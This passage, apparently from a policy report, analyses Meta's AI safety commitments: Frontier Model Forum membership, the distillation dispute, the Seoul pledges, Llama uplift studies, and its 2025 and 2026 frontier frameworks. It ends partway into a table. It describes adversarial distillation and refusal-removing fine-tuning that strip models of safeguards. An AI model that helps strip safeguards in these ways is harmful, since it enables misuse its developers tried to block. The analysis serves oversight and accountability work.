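The members' interests conflict most openly over distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Adversarial Distillation* (23 February 2026) distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation. Authorised distillation includes training a small model on the outputs of a company's own large one, and distilling an open model under a permissive licence. Adversarial distillation often involves covertly accessing someone else's model in breach of its terms of use.

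People who distill a closed model may send it large numbers of hard scientific questions, ask it to set out its reasoning, and train their own model on the replies. They can also have it grade answers and explain the grades. Each of these requests can be innocent, which makes distillation hard to detect. The Forum's safety concern is that the new model picks up the original's abilities without its safeguards.

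In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. The report relied on people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The report did not name Meta as a participant, and nothing public shows whether Meta supplied data, received any or objected.

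The effort served a commercial purpose as well as a safety one. The companies feared that cheap imitations would take away their customers, and according to one anonymous source, US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation cost billions of dollars in annual profit. The Forum had described its 2025 agreement as narrowly limited to national security and public safety. Distillation can fit within those limits because copying may remove a model's safeguards and the agreement covers unauthorised access. But the same information also helps companies that sell closed models protect their income, and a company that gives its models away has much less to gain from it.

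Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a House subcommittee on 4 June that foreign rivals could use adversarial distillation to speed up their own progress, and that anyone could misuse the resulting models if their developers released them openly. He said efforts to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective unless the country also dealt with adversarial distillation. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole did not propose a particular law.

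Two months later, Zuckerberg took a different position in his 2026 essay, which Meta published. He complained that "some have tried to frame distillation as harmful" and argued that models' ability to learn from one another is an important principle of open-source AI. He did not name the Forum, but his complaint fits its February brief and Meserole's testimony quite well.

The Forum and Zuckerberg both accept distillation of open models released under a permissive licence. They differ over closed models. Zuckerberg defends learning from anything a person can observe, which includes a closed model's answers to a customer, even when the terms forbid training on them. He might reply that he was writing about government policy and that a company should still be free to enforce its own terms, but his essay does not make that distinction. He also supports export controls on chips to slow foreign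 laboratories, which is somewhat at odds with leaving those laboratories free to learn from American models.

Detection may not settle the dispute over distillation. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation, and that broader policy tools might be needed. If so, the dispute will move to the federal government, which the Forum does not lobby and which Meta's chief executive has asked to leave distillation alone. Meta's interests could also change, since it now has closed models that others might copy.

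The disagreement has had no visible effect on Meta's membership. In June, Meserole listed the six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and said all of them were party to the information-sharing agreement. As of September 2026, the latest membership change on the Forum's list of announcements was still Meta and Amazon joining.

### Whether membership restrained Meta

Membership does poorly on the four tests of wording, cost, endurance and detection. The membership criteria require guidelines and a review process but do not forbid any particular release. The known costs are fees and staff time, which are small for a company of Meta's size. Meta continued to publish Llama's weights after it joined. It withheld Muse Spark's weights in 2026, but no published Forum rule required it to.

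There is little evidence of endurance, because no Forum rule is known to have conflicted with what Meta wanted to do. The brief on distillation came closest, but it was advice, so Zuckerberg could contradict it without breaking a promise. Lapses are only partly detectable. Anyone can check whether Meta has published safety guidelines, but outsiders can't tell whether a review would delay a model that Meta wanted to release. The other members might know more, but no published rule requires them to report a lapse.

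A defender of the Forum could fairly object that its founders never set it up to police releases. Cybersecurity companies routinely share information about attacks because each wants the others' warnings. Such cooperation needs little enforcement, like the modest tariff cuts in Downs and colleagues' example, which weak threats are enough to sustain. The Forum's May 2025 brief also described an emerging consensus on the level of biological capability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. If companies measure danger in similar ways, outsiders can more easily notice when one sets its limit unusually high.

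This is a good case for having the Forum, but weaker evidence that membership changed Meta. In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that shared information had supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but it gave no example of a model that a company had altered or delayed as a result. Meta could have read the public briefs without joining. If membership changed Meta's models, the confidential warnings are the most likely reason. The Forum now plans to try sharing that kind of information with non-member AI companies.

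## Meta's signature of the Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, a day after the Frontier Model Forum announced its membership, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit. The commitments include a promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, which the Forum's published criteria lack. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

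Meta's July 2023 White House commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and sharing information about risks. Tech Monitor reported that the Seoul text also built on deals from the first global AI summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park later that year.

### What the signatories promised

The text published by the UK government has an introduction and eight numbered commitments. In the introduction, the companies affirm a list of current good practices that repeats, almost item by item, the eight White House commitments Meta had made ten months earlier. The introduction also adds a new duty to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

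The numbered commitments fall under three "outcomes":

- **Managing risk (I to V).** A company will assess the risks of its frontier models and set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. It will explain how it plans to keep risks within those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. It will also keep investing in its ability to do these things.
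- **Accountability (VI).** It will assign people and resources to the work and keep its internal rules under review.
- **Transparency (VII and VIII).** It will tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders play in assessing its models and its compliance. It may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

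The strongest promise is in Commitment IV, which says that "in the extreme" a company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it is unclear when the promise would apply. The law firm Freshfields also read the text to mean that a risk is intolerable when the company itself deems it so. Two companies could therefore keep the promise while releasing very different models. One might set its threshold at any measurable help to a novice who wants to build a weapon, while the other might set it at making an otherwise impossible attack feasible.

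The text puts some limits on this choice. Companies should explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. It should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The UK government announced that 27 countries had separately agreed, at the end of the summit, to develop shared thresholds, but the companies did not promise to adopt them.

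The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A company that trails its rivals could therefore argue that the commitments do not cover its models, much as it could have under the original White House text.

### How the clauses apply to open weights

No clause in the Seoul commitments forbids open release or sets a stricter standard for it, but several are hard to apply to open releases because they assume that a developer can still act on a model after deployment.

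Commitment I requires companies to assess risks across a model's life cycle, including before deployment. They should consider foreseeable misuse and how well their safeguards work. For an open model, foreseeable misuse includes fine-tuning that removes the safeguards, so testing the model with its safeguards intact covers only part of the risk. The developer can keep studying the model after release, but it can apply what it learns only to later models.

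The security clauses cover "unreleased" weights, so Meta must guard a model's weights against thieves and disloyal employees only until it publishes them. This protection is useful because a theft before release would take away Meta's chance to test the model and decide against publishing it. The clauses don't restrict publishing itself, and they matter more for models that Meta intends to keep private.

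The duty to keep risks below a threshold is the most difficult. Under commitment IV, a company should deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risks "would stay below the thresholds". Suppose Meta tests a model and finds that it offers too little help with hacking to reach the threshold. A year later, someone combines the model with better software tools, and it passes the threshold. If Meta has published the weights, it can only warn people. When Meta decides whether to release a model's weights, it therefore has to consider whatever people may do with the copies for as long as they use them.

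A careful open-weight developer would leave a wide margin below its threshold or set a lower threshold for open releases, as Tse and colleagues later recommended. The Seoul text does not require this, but it allows companies to consider how a model will be deployed when they define a threshold.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, nine weeks after signing the commitments. The largest version had 405 billion parameters. Meta had not yet published any risk thresholds, and was not due to for more than six months, so its promise not to deploy a model above a threshold could not yet apply, but its duty to assess risks before releasing a model did not depend on a threshold.

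Meta could not easily have claimed that the model fell outside the pledge, because its own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024), described Llama 3 as comparable in quality to leading models such as GPT-4. GPT-4 was 16 months old by then, so there is some room for argument.

Meta ran two "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model than without it. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) gives the fuller account of the hacking study. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each had an hour to attack a simulated target on Hack The Box, a hacking practice site, using the internet but no language model. They then had another hour for a different challenge of similar difficulty, using both the internet and Llama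 3.1 405B. The researchers measured how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scanning the network to gaining higher-level access, and how long each phase took.

With the model, novices completed 22 percent more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6 percent fewer phases. Neither difference in completion was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge.

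Wan and colleagues acknowledged that success rates varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects, so this result does not rule out smaller ones. Everyone did the unassisted challenge first, so practice may have improved the second result. Other problems may have lowered it. The second hour overlapped with some participants' meetings, and some participants waited for the model to finish long answers so that the observers would have complete output. A 22 percent gain among 31 novices could be due to chance, but it would have justified a larger study with a randomly assigned control group.

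The other study concerned chemical and biological weapons. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Control teams could use only the internet. The others also had Llama 3, connected to web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans on factors including scientific accuracy, detail and the chance of success.

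Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either type of weapon, or for either of the two model sizes tested. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely. This study was better designed than the hacking study because it had a separate control group, and Meta said it had calculated the sample size it needed in advance. But Meta did not publish the number of teams or their scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the study might have missed. The teams also wrote plans but did no laboratory work, where many real attempts would presumably fail.

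Meta did not say what result in either study would have stopped the release, which was a common weakness. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier uplift studies for lacking well-defined criteria, and proposes some, such as testing for material uplift in scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. Without such a criterion, a company has to decide what a worrying result means after seeing it, when it may already want to launch.

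Meta's other cyber tests took some account of open release. To simulate phishing, Wan and colleagues used versions of Llama 3 without the usual safety training, which is closer to what a criminal could obtain by fine-tuning. The 405B model wrote moderately persuasive messages, and human graders scored it 2.62 out of 5, slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's 2.90. When the researchers had Llama 3 attack a Windows computer by itself, every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. However, they had not fine-tuned the model for hacking or given it more elaborate software, which anyone who downloaded the weights could try, and they warned that a skilled attacker who did so might have more success.

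The case for releasing Llama 3 rested partly on comparison with other models. Wan and colleagues judged it unlikely to pose a greater phishing risk than available open and closed models. The 405B model outperformed every model they compared it with at exploiting flaws in small test programs, but they did not consider this a breakthrough.

The finding that Llama 3.1 gave hackers little help is believable. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* later tested much newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and still found mostly insignificant uplift when people had to complete a whole attack. But Meta's results are now out of date and can't support the release of a later model.

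Meta appears to have assessed the risks before deployment, as commitment I requires, but it is doubtful that it did so because of Seoul. Meta had released the first version of its cyber test suite in 2023, and Wan and colleagues cited the White House commitments among the documents that called for measuring these risks. If a pledge affected the testing of Llama 3.1, the earlier White House pledge is at least as likely to have done so. The release itself followed Meta's established practice.

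### The Paris deadline

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the deadline. In a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies, Meta said the framework was "in line with the commitment we made" in Seoul.

Meta's safety framework is the best evidence that signing the commitments changed its conduct. Meta had not published one before, the pledge called for one by a set date, and Meta produced it just in time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks and six had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The other two had published something else. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a summary of existing practices from IBM and a framework from Samsung for AI that runs on its devices.

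Meta's membership in the Frontier Model Forum may also have led it to publish its framework, because members had to publish safety guidelines. All six members signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks, and Meta may not have wanted to be the only member without one.

Meta met the deadline, but The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, reported nine days after it that ten of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, had not fully met the pledge. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and it gave six companies an F. Its announcement did not include a grade for Meta. It also found all the companies' risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those published on time.

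### How assessors scored Meta

Stelling and colleagues, writing for the organisation SaferAI, examined the 12 published frameworks in much more detail. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 percent, if it did not mention the subject, to 100 percent, if its treatment was exemplary. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Researchers scored the frameworks first, and two colleagues then checked the scores for consistency.

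Meta scored 21 percent overall, fourth of the 12 companies and slightly above the median of 18 percent. It received 27 percent for analysing and evaluating risk, 23 percent for identifying it, 20 percent for treating it and 15 percent for governance. These scores are low, but the standard was deliberately demanding, and a company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored only 54 percent. Meta had the highest score of any company, 41 percent, for working out how a model might lead to a catastrophe, because it published concrete threat scenarios.

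Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written promises, not how companies carried them out. They also gave credit for having a process regardless of its quality. They noted that a company could score well for defining a threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model. Meta also gained from its relatively detailed commitments to monitor models after deployment, even though it can't observe most uses of the weights it publishes.

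The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a broader review, ranked Meta fourth of nine companies, with a D+. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, including answers to a survey that Meta completed. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Meta's highest grade was a C- for safety frameworks, and its lowest was an F for existential safety planning.

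Meta received a D+ for information sharing, an area in which the Seoul commitments were one of ten indicators. The experts graded each area as a whole, so the D+ is not a grade for the Seoul commitments alone. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reported that the institute's first index, in December 2024, gave Meta an F overall. Meta has improved since then, but the first index used 42 indicators, so the comparison is approximate.

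Wang and colleagues' review of the White House commitments is a rough check on the older practices that the Seoul text repeats. Meta satisfied 20 of the review's 30 indicators, the same number as Amazon. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, but early signatories also scored higher, and Wang and colleagues suspected that those companies' practices were already closer to the commitments. The scoring was quite lenient where the wording was vague. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

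| Assessment | Subject | Meta's result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of compliance with the White House commitments, to the end of 2024 | 66.7%, joint fifth of 16 | OpenAI, 83.3% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Text of the safety frameworks promised in Seoul | 21%, fourth of 12 | Anthropic, 34% |
| Future of Life Institute | Overall safety practices, to June 2026 | D+, fourth of nine | Anthropic, C+ |

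Meta's rank depends heavily on what the assessors count. Stelling and colleagues placed it one point above Google DeepMind, whereas another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since other reviews also consider safety research and the documents that companies publish with their models. Meta appears to score better for its promises than for its wider safety record.

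### What happens to a signatory that fails

Like other voluntary pledges, the Seoul commitments set no penalty for a breach. They also name nobody to investigate suspected breaches and include no procedure for removing a signatory. A company that misses a deadline or releases a model above its own threshold may face bad publicity, a poor grade from a watchdog, and complaints from its home government.

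According to the introduction to the commitments, the signatories' approaches "may evolve", provided the companies tell the public and give their reasons. These approaches are detailed in commitments I to VIII and include the promise not to deploy a model above the threshold. The provision could mean only that a company may adjust its methods as the science improves, or that it may rewrite even that promise as long as it explains why. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger limit. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

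Even if a company never changes the text of its safety framework, it may be hard to tell whether the company has broken a commitment. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that when a reviewer grades commitments as written, the verdict may depend heavily on interpretation. As one remedy, it discusses translating each commitment into specific controls that a reviewer can check, as auditors already do in finance. For example, a control for a promise to assess a model before release might require a dated report and a named person's approval before the weights are published. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that Meta set up a way to audit its framework.

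## The 2025 Frontier AI Framework and its promise to withhold models

In its Frontier AI Framework of 3 February 2025, Meta set out for the first time when it would refuse to release a model and when it would stop building one. The Seoul commitments had called for such a document. Meta still called open-source AI "not optional" in the announcement, which Longterm Wiki's *Meta Approach to Frontier AI* reproduces, and wrote in the framework that it intended to keep releasing models openly (Meta, 2025).

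Meta's *Competition and Innovation* page describes the framework as a guide to how the company considers risk when it decides on releases, but the framework also contains firmer language, including the instructions "Stop development" and "Do not release". How much Meta had promised depends on the conditions attached to those instructions.

### From outcomes to a decision

Most developers set their thresholds for biological risks by what a model can do, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). Meta started from the harm it wanted to prevent and worked backwards. It argued that people can use the same ability to help or to harm, and that abilities change quickly while the worst outcomes stay much the same.

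The first step was to name those outcomes. Each had to meet four criteria. Meta had to be able to trace a path to the outcome and simulate part of it. The outcome had to be catastrophic. Its effects had to be immediate or beyond remedy. And it had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already bring it about at that scale or cost with existing tools. Meta listed six:

- automated compromise, from start to finish, of a company network that follows the best security practice
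- automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can repair them
- widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams at scale
- the spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill
- the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people
- the development, by highly skilled people, of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities

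Next, Meta's staff and outside experts would describe threat scenarios. For the fraud outcome, the scenario is a system that runs a whole scam, from befriending the victim to moving the money, for much less than criminals pay for such services on the black market. Each scenario covers only one essential part of how a catastrophe could happen. Meta kept the detailed steps of its scenarios private because it was still deciding how to balance transparency and security.

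Meta then identified the abilities each scenario requires. To run a scam, for example, a model has to plan and carry out long tasks on websites and with other software. Meta would test an early version of the model for these "enabling capabilities" and repeat the tests towards the end of training. The first round was mainly meant to rule out danger. If the model lacked any of the abilities a scenario needed, training would continue under observation. If it had them all, Meta would test whether the model could make the scenario happen. Throughout, Meta would decide which tests to run by comparing the model with a "reference class" of similar models, both its own and other companies'.

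The Frontier AI Framework specified no fixed set of tests and no pass mark. Meta wrote that the science was too immature for either, so its experts would weigh the evidence and senior managers would approve the final judgement, which would place the model at one of three risk thresholds. A leadership team would then consider the risk that remained after mitigation and either approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards.

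### What each threshold required

| Threshold | Condition | Instruction | Access to the model | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context | Stop development | A small number of experts | Pause, try to reduce the risk to moderate, and look for other barriers to the catastrophe |
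| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable any scenario | Do not release | A core research team | Reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | The model would not give significant uplift | Release | Depends on the release plan | Choose mitigations according to the test results and the release plan |

The "uniquely enable" condition was very demanding. Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in the outcome, and added that a model is critical if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, if two companies build equally dangerous models, neither model is critical, because a criminal denied one could use the other.

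Meta also inferred from the test that if a model doesn't uniquely enable a scenario, that part of the route is still a barrier, so nobody can use the model to reach the catastrophe. That inference is doubtful, since a model can fail the test because the barrier is already gone, for instance if another model gets people past it.

Such a model also doesn't clearly fit any risk level in the table. It isn't critical because it isn't unique, and it isn't high because a high-risk model "does not enable execution of any threat scenario" and this one does. If Meta measured the model's uplift against what the other model already provided, it could well have rated the model moderate. The definitions allow this, though Meta may not have intended it.

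A project could have continued after a critical rating. Meta would pause development and try to reduce the risk to moderate. It would also look for further obstacles between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and rate the model again. If the rating dropped to high, Meta could resume development but not release the model. Development would stay stopped only if Meta found neither an adequate mitigation nor another obstacle.

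Meta could, in effect, release a high-risk model once it had mitigated the risk. The framework's instruction for high-risk models was "Do not release", and Meta repeated elsewhere in the text that it would not release such a model externally. But Meta was also meant to reduce the risk to moderate, and it described its restrictions as lasting "until risks can be mitigated". The instruction for moderate-risk models was "Release". Meta therefore promised to withhold a model only for as long as it judged the model high-risk, with no set duration.

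Meta added that it would weigh benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release any model below critical risk, including high-risk models. If Meta had already ruled out releasing high-risk models, it is unclear what their benefits could change, unless they were meant to affect how hard Meta looked for mitigations.

These terms were fairly typical of the industry. METR compared the 12 frameworks that companies had published by March 2025 and found that eight set conditions for halting deployment and seven set conditions for halting development. Meta's framework had both. OpenAI's rules at the time had a similar structure. The company would deploy a model only if its risk after mitigation was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

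### Version 1.1

The wording above comes from version 1.1 of the framework. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy and lists its date as 3 February 2025, the same day as the first version. Meta still calls the document the first iteration in that copy.

Meta has left little record of the revision. The change log in its April 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists an initial version of 3 February 2025 and no other version until April 2026. METR's index of safety policies has a "last updated" entry for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not for Meta.

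Version 1.1 probably made only small changes to Meta's framework. In March 2025 METR quoted long passages from it, including the definition of the thresholds, the six outcomes and the security measures at each level. These passages match version 1.1 except for a few differences in punctuation and articles. IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems*, a news report on the first version, described the same measures for critical and high-risk models.

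This comparison is inconclusive, because METR may already have been quoting version 1.1. Meta's announcement also has a second date, 14 July 2025, which could mark an edit to the web page or a new version of the framework. There is no sign that Meta loosened its promise between the two versions. Still, a company that makes its own rules should log even minor corrections, or outsiders can't be sure which text it was following when it released a model.

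### One invented model, released in two ways

Meta rated a model together with its release plan. The framework distinguished closed deployment inside Meta's products, limited release to trusted partners, and full release of the weights. Meta said it would prepare a model for testing based on the planned release and include tools an attacker might add. A hypothetical model called Tern shows how much the release plan could matter. All the figures are invented too, since Meta published none.

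Suppose criminals pay $1,000 on the black market for somebody to run one long scam, and Meta decides that a model enables the fraud scenario if it can do the whole job for under $200. Tern is very good at sustained, friendly conversation. Without safeguards, it can find and befriend a victim, but a person still has to move the money, and the scam costs $500 with Tern's help. Tern halves the cost without completing the scenario, which Meta's experts call significant uplift.

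Meta first plans a closed release of Tern on its own servers, where filters check for repeated scripts and staff close suspicious accounts. Testers posing as a criminal gang keep losing their accounts, and each scam they complete costs them $950. That is barely less than before, so Meta rates Tern as moderate risk and releases it in its app.

Meta then considers publishing the weights. A tester downloads Tern, removes its refusals with a little fine-tuning and runs it on rented computers without filters. The cost falls back to $500. This makes Tern high-risk as an open release, and Meta must withhold the weights until it finds a mitigation that works inside them. Meta did not say outright that its testers would remove the safeguards this way, but they could hardly assess an open release properly without doing so.

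A stronger version, Tern 2, can also move the money. It completes the whole scam for $100, which no other tool can do. If Meta plans an open release and can't mitigate the risk, Tern 2 is critical and Meta must stop developing it. If Meta plans a closed release with effective controls, it has mitigated the risk "in the proposed deployment context" and may continue developing it. One commentator predicted that Meta could almost always avoid having to stop by narrowing its release plans. Meta could do this, but that isn't necessarily a fault in the framework, because if the controls work, halting development would mainly guard against theft of the weights.

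A model's rating depends just as much on what other models can do. Meta's definition of an uplift study allowed the comparison group to use existing AI models. Suppose a rival publishes an open model that runs the scam for $520. Compared with that model, the original Tern saves a criminal only $20. Meta could then rate Tern moderate and publish its weights, even though Tern is just as useful to criminals as before.

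Other companies had avoided part of this problem by fixing the date of the comparison. In the policies that METR collected, Anthropic compared one of its weapons thresholds with the online resources of 2023, and Google DeepMind compared one of its hacking thresholds with the AI tools of 2024. With a fixed baseline, Tern would stay high-risk whatever its rivals published, but a company could have to withhold a model that adds nothing to what everybody already has.

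### Criticism of the framework

Three days after Meta published the framework, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed the company's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release. The group's response, *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), called this a "refreshing concession" from a company that had campaigned hard for open-source AI. Another commentator had not expected such a strong commitment from Meta. The objections were mostly about how rarely the promise would apply and who would know if Meta broke it.

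The Center for AI Policy asked what "uniquely" meant, and whether a model would fall below the threshold if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same thing. It also objected that a model had to have all the enabling capabilities for a scenario, so one that helped with only a single important step would not count. The commentator who predicted that Meta would narrow its release plans also thought the threshold for the cyber outcomes was very high.

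Meta's defenders could answer that these strict conditions applied to the decision to stop development. To withhold a model, Meta needed only to find significant uplift, which it defined as significantly better performance on key capabilities or tasks. A model that helped greatly with one step could qualify. The Frontier Model Forum also supported thresholds based on outcomes, because they connect a model to the eventual harm and let developers set graded levels below it. A developer that looked only at abilities might withhold a model that was good at chemistry even if nobody could do much damage with it.

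This answer works for the complaint about "all" the capabilities if Meta ran the studies that separate high from moderate, but Meta said only that its deeper evaluations "may include" them. The answer doesn't help with the moving baseline, because uplift is also measured against whatever else is available.

One reader found the opposite problem, that the bar for critical might be too low. If an outcome is "net new" because nobody can yet achieve it so cheaply, then any model that lowers the cost uniquely enables the outcome at the new price, and no model would ever be merely high-risk. This reading seems mistaken, because each scenario describes a substantial piece of work, and a model can speed up parts of that work without completing it, as Tern did. But Meta left room for the confusion by putting no figures on the costs.

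Another weakness is that Meta did not promise a safety margin for future tools and software that an attacker might use to strengthen a model. It said it would account for those "in the current ecosystem."

Meta gave four examples of mitigations: fine-tuning, misuse filters with response procedures, checks on users' location and sanctions status, and staged release. Critics found the list thin. These measures offer even less protection for open weights, because users can reverse the fine-tuning and switch off the filters, a location check can't stop people from passing copies on, and a staged release only gives defenders some extra time.

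In Meta's favour, it had promised a result and left the method open. If nothing on the list, however short, reduces an open model's risk to moderate, the rules require Meta to withhold the weights. Meta also referred readers to its Llama papers for more detail. But the framework did not explain what evidence would persuade Meta that a mitigation worked, and that evidence matters more when there are few proven methods.

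Another complaint was that Meta would protect critical models against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". One critic took this to mean that Meta would protect them when it suited Meta. The phrase did not qualify the promise not to release these models, and no company can promise perfect security, whatever it spends. But a model is as dangerous if thieves publish it as if Meta does, so a limit on security spending weakens the promise to withhold.

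The Center for AI Policy thought it strange that Meta considered only deliberate misuse when experts expected AI agents to become much more common. METR's comparison shows that several rivals treated automated AI research as a threat in its own right. Meta considered it only as something that might make a model better at causing the harms already on its list.

Meta wanted the listed risks to be ones it could simulate, and it argued that a short list would keep its staff from spreading their efforts across theoretical dangers. It also said it would hold workshops with experts to find new outcomes. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the top score for this kind of work and praised it for recognising that frontier AI may cause harms nobody has predicted. They also noted that no other company monitored risk outside the model's own capabilities. Meta reserved the right to remove outcomes that no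 longer met its criteria. If an outcome stopped being "net new" because rivals' models had made it possible, Meta could have dropped it just as it became a real danger.

The Center for AI Policy pointed out that no American law required Meta to follow its framework, and called for binding independent evaluations. Under the framework, Meta's managers would choose the tests, interpret the results and approve the rating, with help from outsiders "where appropriate". Stelling and colleagues ranked Meta among the bottom three companies for risk governance. METR found a schedule for evaluations in nine of the 12 frameworks it reviewed, but not in Meta's.

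Meta's best answer was that outsiders can test an open model themselves, but they can't check Meta's decision to release a model until the model is out.

MIRI, a research institute that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, criticized Meta's framework and four other documents in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It argued that none of the companies had an adequate strategy for catastrophic risk, and that they fell short of what mature industries expect of a risk assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* was milder about such frameworks in general, finding that companies' thresholds are often implicit and show up in the response a company chooses, such as delaying a release, rather than resting on measured evidence of harm. Meta's thresholds were explicit about the response but much vaguer about the evidence, as Meta more or less acknowledged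 when it declined to set numerical limits.

### Llama 4

Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, two months after publishing the framework. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later technical summary, Meta published the weights of two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which it had used as a teacher for the others. The preview does not show that Meta decided to withhold Behemoth under the framework.

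If the framework applied to Scout and Maverick and Meta followed it, Meta must have rated both models moderate, the only level at which it allowed itself to release a model. This is an inference, because Meta's model card for Llama 4 did not name the risk threshold assigned in either of the framework's domains. The card did describe tests in both. On cyberattacks, Meta concluded that the models did not plausibly enable a catastrophic outcome. On chemical and biological weapons, it said that experts had helped design the tests but did not report the findings.

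Even Meta's conclusion on cyberattacks addressed only whether Llama 4 was critical-risk, meaning that it could enable a catastrophic outcome. A model below that level could still give attackers significant uplift and be high-risk, and Meta had promised not to release high-risk models. To show that Llama 4 was moderate-risk, Meta would have had to report how much the models helped an attacker and what it had compared them with. It had published some figures of this kind for Llama 3.1 the year before, when it had not yet set risk thresholds.

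The framework didn't require any of this. In it, Meta said it planned to continue sharing information through model cards and research papers, but didn't specify what they would contain. Meta didn't promise preparedness reports justifying each rating until April 2026. Outsiders could download and test Scout and Maverick, but they couldn't repeat Meta's assessment because Meta had withheld the details of its scenarios and set no numerical limits. A laboratory that found Llama 4 worryingly helpful to hackers could have criticised the release, but it would have struggled to prove that Meta had broken its own rule.

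The rule may not have covered Llama 4. In the framework's opening section, Meta applied it to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but the definitions at the end limit "frontier AI" to models that exceed them. When Meta replaced the definition in April 2026, it quoted the narrower version as the old one. On the narrower reading, Meta could have published any model that only equalled its best rivals without applying the thresholds.

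Llama 4 is therefore a weak test of the promise. Meta released the weights, as it had with earlier versions of Llama, and did so soon enough after publishing the framework that much of the work on the models must already have been complete. It may have followed every step and found little danger. But it gave up nothing that outsiders could see, and it published too little for them to check whether it would have decided differently about a more dangerous model.

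## The 2026 revisions of Meta's framework

Meta replaced the 2025 framework after 14 months with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, dated 7 April 2026. In the change log at the end, Meta recorded that it had changed its instruction for critical-risk models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and its instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a Meta post from 8 April, calls the new version "more rigorous". It covers the wider range of risks and the new safety reports but doesn't mention the removal of "Stop" and "Do not release".

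The new version is arguably stricter, because a dangerous model is more likely to trigger the rules and Meta must disclose more about such models, but it is also arguably weaker, because no threshold now leads to an outright ban.

### The new thresholds

| Threshold | Condition in April 2026 | Instruction in 2025 | Instruction in April 2026 |
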